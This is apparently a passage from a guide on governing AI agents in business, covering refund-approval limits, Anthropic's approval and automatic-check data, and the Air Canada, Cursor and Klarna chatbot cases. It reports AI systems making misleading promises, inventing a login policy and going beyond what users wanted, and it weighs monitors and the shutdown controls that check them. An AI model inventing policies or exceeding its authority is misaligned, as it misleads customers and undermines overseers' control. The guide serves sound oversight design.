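These levels require much less work than approving everything. Suppose that besides the 9,000 small refunds, a month brings 900 refusals, 95 refunds that need one approval and 5 that need two. If each refusal or single-approval refund takes three minutes to review, and each two-approval refund takes ten minutes per person, the reviews take about 51 hours, compared with at least 500 for reviewing every request.

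### Testing the rule before each release

Before each release, a tester tries to break the limits in the test shop:

| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Refund £200 | The payment goes through |
| Refund £201 | The payment waits for one approval |
| Send five refunds of £50 on a £300 order | The fifth waits for approval |
| Refund £80 on a £60 order | The payment system rejects it |
| Have one employee give both approvals | The system rejects the second approval |
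| Disconnect the approval system | No refund above £200 goes out |
| Delete an order record | The database rejects the command |
| Switch the agent off | No further refunds go out |

The tester sends these requests from the agent's account without involving the model. If the tester instead asked the agent for a £500 refund and the agent declined, that might only show that the model followed its instructions that time. An instruction that fails once in 1,000 attempts would pass a test of 100 attempts about 90% of the time. A limit either rejects the payment or doesn't, so the tester learns much more from a few attempts around each boundary.

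The last test matters because the retailer has promised to stop the agent when errors reach a set limit, and a manager who can only ask the agent to stop cannot keep that promise.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

The retailer's levels depend on what an action could do. A company could instead base approval requirements on how someone made a change. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that Amazon had done this after a series of outages. Junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

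*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. The Financial Times said that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting about them.

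Amazon calls the report of new approval requirements false. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

Other reports suggest that Amazon did tighten its controls in some way. Roytburg cites documents obtained by CNBC in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, drawing on Business Insider, describes a 90-day reset covering 335 critical systems, during which engineers must document their changes and get two reviews. NDTV's account and Amazon's denial could both be accurate if the reset applies to all changes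 to those systems, with or without AI.

A rule based on the importance of the system would also be better than the reported sign-off rule, which depends on engineers declaring that they used AI. Morgan & Morgan's rule on citations had the same weakness. The sign-off rule might also have missed the one incident that Amazon connects with AI, because an engineer who reads bad advice from an AI tool and then makes the change by hand may not think of it as AI-assisted. Amazon says its systems let that engineer's error affect more than it should have, and a limit on how much one change can affect would help whatever caused the error.

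The sign-off rule would also take a lot of senior engineers' time. If 40 engineers each make three AI-assisted changes a day, and a senior engineer spends 15 minutes reviewing each change, the reviews take 30 hours a day. That would occupy five senior engineers full-time, assuming each can review for six hours a day.

### How often people approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally prompted users by default for approval before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

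Most of the commands were probably safe, but users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Plans may give people more to disagree with, though the gap is also consistent with people reading plans but approving commands without reading them.

Anthropic tested this more directly by having a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Automation bias may explain some of the approvals, but the decline suggests that the number of requests is a problem in itself.

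The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, so engineers protecting their own company's data might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing the requests with an automatic check. Still, 13.6% is so low that a company relying on frequent approvals should test its own engineers with planted requests.

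Approvals also take time. A developer who receives 100 requests a day and spends ten seconds on each loses about 17 minutes, not counting the interruptions. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, so a team that requires approval for every action may find that its developers turn the checks off altogether.

### Fewer requests, screening and easy reversal

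The simplest remedy is for agents to ask for approval only before consequential actions. Anthropic's automatic mode lets Claude read files and edit those inside the project without asking, because developers can undo such edits with version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. The refund agent's levels work the same way, so staff receive 1,000 requests a month instead of 10,000.

Software can screen the remaining actions. In Anthropic's experiment, its automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so both together would have blocked just under 90%. In real use, Anthropic's safety systems flagged some sessions for review. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. This comparison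 is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

The check did worse on real mistakes in Anthropic's earlier tests. It missed 17% of 52 cases where Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic accepted that the automatic mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

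Screening therefore suits the middle of the range, where errors are serious but bearable. The retailer could hold small refunds that look unusual, such as a customer's fourth in a month or one for a parcel that has not come back. If the software held 2% of the 9,000 small refunds, staff would have 180 more to check, which would take nine hours. For refunds above £2,000, the retailer should keep its two approvers, because even good screening sometimes lets a bad payment through.

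An organisation can accept more errors when an action is easy to reverse. Replit automatically saves a project's state at milestones, and a customer can return to any of them with one click. By default, going back leaves the database unchanged, and restoring the production database is a separate procedure. A team should practise that procedure before it needs it, and keep the backups where the agent's account cannot delete them. Restoring a shop's database from a morning backup would erase that afternoon's orders, unless the shop had recorded them elsewhere.

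The retailer can delay sending refunds, because a backup can't restore money that has left the account. If the payment system holds each refund for an hour, an employee who spots a fault within that time can cancel the payments at no loss. Customers would hardly notice the delay, since card refunds often take days to arrive.

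## Customer support: Air Canada's chatbot and what support staff may promise

A chatbot can tell a customer that a £900 refund is on its way even if the retailer's payment system blocks it. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages because its chatbot had misled a customer about a refund.

### What the chatbot told Jake Moffatt

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, while looking for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply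 linked to a page that contradicted it by excluding requests made after travel was complete.

Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee quoted a bereavement fare of about C$380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee discussed applying for it afterwards. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for full-price tickets to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction the day before flying home.

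In February 2023, after weeks of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A representative admitted that it contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada offered a C$200 coupon but not the refund, and Moffatt took the dispute to the tribunal.

### Why the airline was responsible

Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed them a duty of care and had carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, interpreted this, in his own words, as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

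Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also pointed out that the linked page had the correct rule, but it did not explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the website against another.

The flights would have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement rate, so Rivers awarded the difference of C$650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. Moffatt had claimed C$880, so paying the whole claim at the start would have cost Air Canada C$68 more than losing did and saved its staff the work of defending the case.

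### How far the ruling reaches

The tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000, according to the law firm Lerners, and Business Law Today notes that its ruling is not a court decision. Courts may find the reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) considers the ruling an incremental step because earlier law already dealt with liability for pre-programmed tools.

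Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It relied on its contract terms without submitting the relevant part, and it gave no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so an employee may have scripted the misleading sentence. A company that produced a clear contract term, or evidence of careful testing, might do better.

### The login policy that Cursor didn't have

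Air Canada's chatbot offered customers too much, whereas the AI support agent for Cursor, a coding assistant made by Anysphere, invented a restriction. In April 2025, customers found that Cursor logged them out when they switched devices. According to *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), "Sam" from customer support replied by email that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy, but Sam was an AI system and the policy did not exist.

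The story spread among programmers on Hacker News and Reddit. Some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions, and others complained about the lack of transparency. Co-founder Michael Truell wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy," eWeek reports. He later said the company now labelled AI replies clearly, still used them as a "first filter" for support emails, and had refunded the developer who raised the issue, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

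Slashdot attributes the logouts to a software fault that affected slow connections, while eWeek blames a security update. Either way, the invented policy could have hidden the problem, because customers who think logouts are deliberate have little reason to report them.

Labelling AI replies stops customers from mistaking Sam for a person, but it doesn't help them tell a real policy from an invented one. Cursor also needed a way to prevent or catch invented policies.

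Cursor has continued to automate support, at least for its own staff, and Truell said in December 2025 that the company had automated about 80% of their tickets (Fortune, 2025). Internal support is safer to experiment with because an employee who doubts an answer can ask a colleague.

### What Klarna saved, and what it changed

Klarna, a Swedish bank and payments company, shows why businesses accept these risks. OpenAI's *Klarna* reports that in its first month, in 2024, the company's AI assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers finished their business in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

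If the assistant handled the same number of conversations every month, the gain would be about $1.45 per conversation. A mistake that cost Klarna $290 in 1 of every 200 conversations would cancel out that gain.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). He wanted customers to know they could always reach a person, and Klarna began recruiting support staff.

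That was a smaller reversal than it may sound. The new scheme had two agents at the time, and a spokesperson said Klarna was "very much still AI-first". Klarna had also never stopped using people. It was outsourcing work to a few thousand human agents, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. CXM (2025) reports that by November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million. Siemiatkowski still expects Klarna's workforce to shrink from 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030 as people leave, according to Fortune (2026).

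March (2025) reports in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that Siemiatkowski now wants AI to handle simple tasks, such as checking a payment's status, and skilled staff to handle complex problems. He also conceded that Klarna's automated phone menus and help pages had not been the best, so a company with better ones might save less from AI.

Companies can save money with chatbots without employing fewer people. Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores, has a chatbot that can handle about 47% of enquiries, and it retrained many employees as interior design advisers, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*.

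Ivanova reports that the tech writer Gergely Orosz found Klarna's assistant "underwhelming" because it recited the company's documents and quickly passed him to a person. But he praised it for not making things up. A retailer that wants to avoid Air Canada's mistake could reasonably choose a chatbot with these limits.

### What a chatbot may promise

The retailer's risk appetite statement covers refunds but not promises. Its directors could add:

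> Our chatbot may quote our published policies and confirm a refund of up to £200 once the payment system has accepted it. It may not promise anything else, refuse a request, or explain a rule or fault that we have not published. If a customer reasonably relies on a wrong promise from the chatbot, we honour it.

The engineers can then decide how the chatbot should handle common questions:

| Customer's question | Chatbot's response |
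|---|---|
| Where is my order? | Give the status in the order record |
| How long do I have to return this? | Quote the returns policy word for word, with a link |
| Will I get my £60 back? | Confirm the refund only after the payment system has accepted it |
| Will you pay for my wasted taxi fare? | Pass the request to an employee |
| Why can't I log in? | Quote a published notice about the fault, or admit that it doesn't know and pass the question on |

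The chatbot confirms a refund only after the payment system accepts it, so it promises only refunds that the refund agent's permission levels allow. The website and the chatbot should also take each policy from the same text, so that they can't contradict each other as Air Canada's did.

Software can hold back any reply that contains a sum or deadline found in neither the order record nor the policies. However, it would probably let through "Don't worry, we'll make sure you're not out of pocket", which promises to cover the customer's losses without mentioning a number.

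Refusals can be hard to spot too. If the chatbot tells a customer that the 30-day return period has ended, the customer will probably give up, even though no employee has refused the return. The chatbot should therefore quote the rule and offer to send the request to an employee.

### When a customer needs a person

Some conversations should go to an employee even if the chatbot could answer the question. Klarna's CEO has predicted that talking to a real person will become "a VIP thing" that customers may pay extra for, according to Semafor's *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski’s blunt truths about Klarna’s AI-first future*. Charging extra may be fine for advice on choosing a sofa, but the retailer shouldn't charge anyone to talk to an employee in the situations below.

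| Situation | What the customer might write | Who takes over | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | "The charger is smoking" | Duty manager | At once, day or night |
| Medical need | "My insulin has to stay cold and the fridge hasn't come" | Support employee | 15 minutes |
| Bereavement | "Dad died before his coat arrived" | Employee trained for these cases | 1 hour |
| Legal threat | "I'll see you in small claims court" | Complaints manager | Same working day |
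| Request for a person | "Let me talk to a human" | Support employee | 15 minutes |

If there is danger, the chatbot should also immediately display a fixed safety message with the emergency number.

A list of trigger words is a simple way to detect these situations, but it will miss some and flag harmless messages. Suppose 100 of the retailer's 10,000 monthly conversations involve one of the first four situations. The list catches 70 of them and also flags 300 harmless messages, such as "This dress is to die for." At six minutes each, the 370 hand-overs take 37 hours, 30 of them on false alarms. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend to reach the 70 customers.

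The 30 missed conversations are the bigger problem, and they are hard to find because a random sample of 400 unflagged conversations would contain only one or two of them. Staff will find more by searching complaints and repeat contacts, and they can then add those customers' words to the list.

The employee who takes over also needs to see the whole conversation. Moffatt spoke to an employee on the first day. If that employee had read the chatbot's answer, they could have corrected it before Moffatt bought the return ticket five days later.

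### Correcting a wrong answer

Support staff might receive this instruction:

> If our chatbot gave a customer a wrong answer, apologise and give them the right one. Do not tell them they should have checked the website. Find the conversation in our records. If the customer reasonably relied on a promise worth up to £200, honour it now. Pass larger promises to a manager the same day. Report every wrong answer so we can correct it and find the other customers who received it.

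Air Canada's representative admitted the mistake and said the airline had noted it. An employee with the authority to pay could have ended the dispute at that point.

Suppose the directors tolerate a wrong promise or an invented rule in 1 of every 200 conversations, which is 50 a month. If putting each one right costs £40 on average, the retailer will spend £2,000 a month. It doesn't have to pay a customer who spent 20 messages coaxing the chatbot into offering a free television, because nobody could reasonably rely on that offer. The stored conversation protects the retailer against edited screenshots.

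The same mistake repeated to 3,000 customers would cost £120,000, at the same average of £40 each. Once more than 20 customers have received the same wrong promise, the head of support should decide how to put it right for all of them.

If the chatbot invents a restriction, the retailer has no promise to honour, so it has to write to everyone who received the answer and undo the consequences, for example by restoring an order that a customer cancelled. A public correction like Truell's on Reddit may not reach customers who believed the first reply.

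Other customers will ask for a person to review a decision. EU and UK law gives people a right to this for some automated decisions, but support staff shouldn't have to work out whether it applies. They can log the request, give the customer a date for the answer and pause any late fees. The reviewer should be someone who did not make the original decision, and should do more than read the chatbot's explanation back to the customer.

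### How complaints reach the directors

Klarna's early results included customer satisfaction on a par with that of human agents and a 25% drop in repeat enquiries. Both measures are useful, but the retailer also needs to count wrong answers, because a customer who believes one may be satisfied and have no reason to ask again. Moffatt's conversation with Air Canada's chatbot, for example, could easily have counted as a success on the day it took place.

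| Indicator | Tolerance | Limit | Action at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong promises and invented rules in a weekly sample of 400 conversations | 2 | 6 | The chatbot only quotes policies and passes everything else to staff |
| Complaints a month about the chatbot's answers that staff find justified | 10 | 25 | The directors review what the chatbot may promise |
| Time between the first report of a wrong answer and its correction | 4 hours | 24 hours | Staff take over all questions on that subject |

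A chatbot that stays exactly at the tolerance of 1 in 200 will reach the first limit by chance about once every 60 weeks.

The tolerance for complaints assumes that 1 in 5 affected customers complains. If only 1 in 50 does, ten complaints mean 500 wrong answers, which is ten times what the directors tolerate. The retailer therefore needs the sample as well.

The directors should also see what the controls cost. If employees would otherwise spend three minutes on each of the 10,000 requests, the chatbot frees 500 hours a month, worth £10,000 at £20 an hour. Staff still spend 51 of those hours deciding refusals and large refunds, 37 on hand-overs and about 87 on the weekly samples. That leaves 325 hours, worth £6,500. Putting wrong answers right costs the retailer another £2,000, which reduces the saving to £4,500. The chatbot is still worth having, but it saves less than half of the original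 £10,000.

Klarna's board is responsible for setting its risk appetite, according to the company's *Annual Report 2025*. In Semafor's *Klarna on the fight for ‘top of wallet’* (2026), Siemiatkowski describes a process for weighing the consequences for consumers before approving major new products. The retailer could use a similar process whenever it wants to let the chatbot promise more, with complaints about the chatbot's existing promises as evidence.

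If most of the justified complaints in one month concern sale items, the directors could have staff answer every question about sale items, or they could simplify the returns policy. Simplifying the policy is probably cheaper if customers get it wrong as often as the chatbot does.
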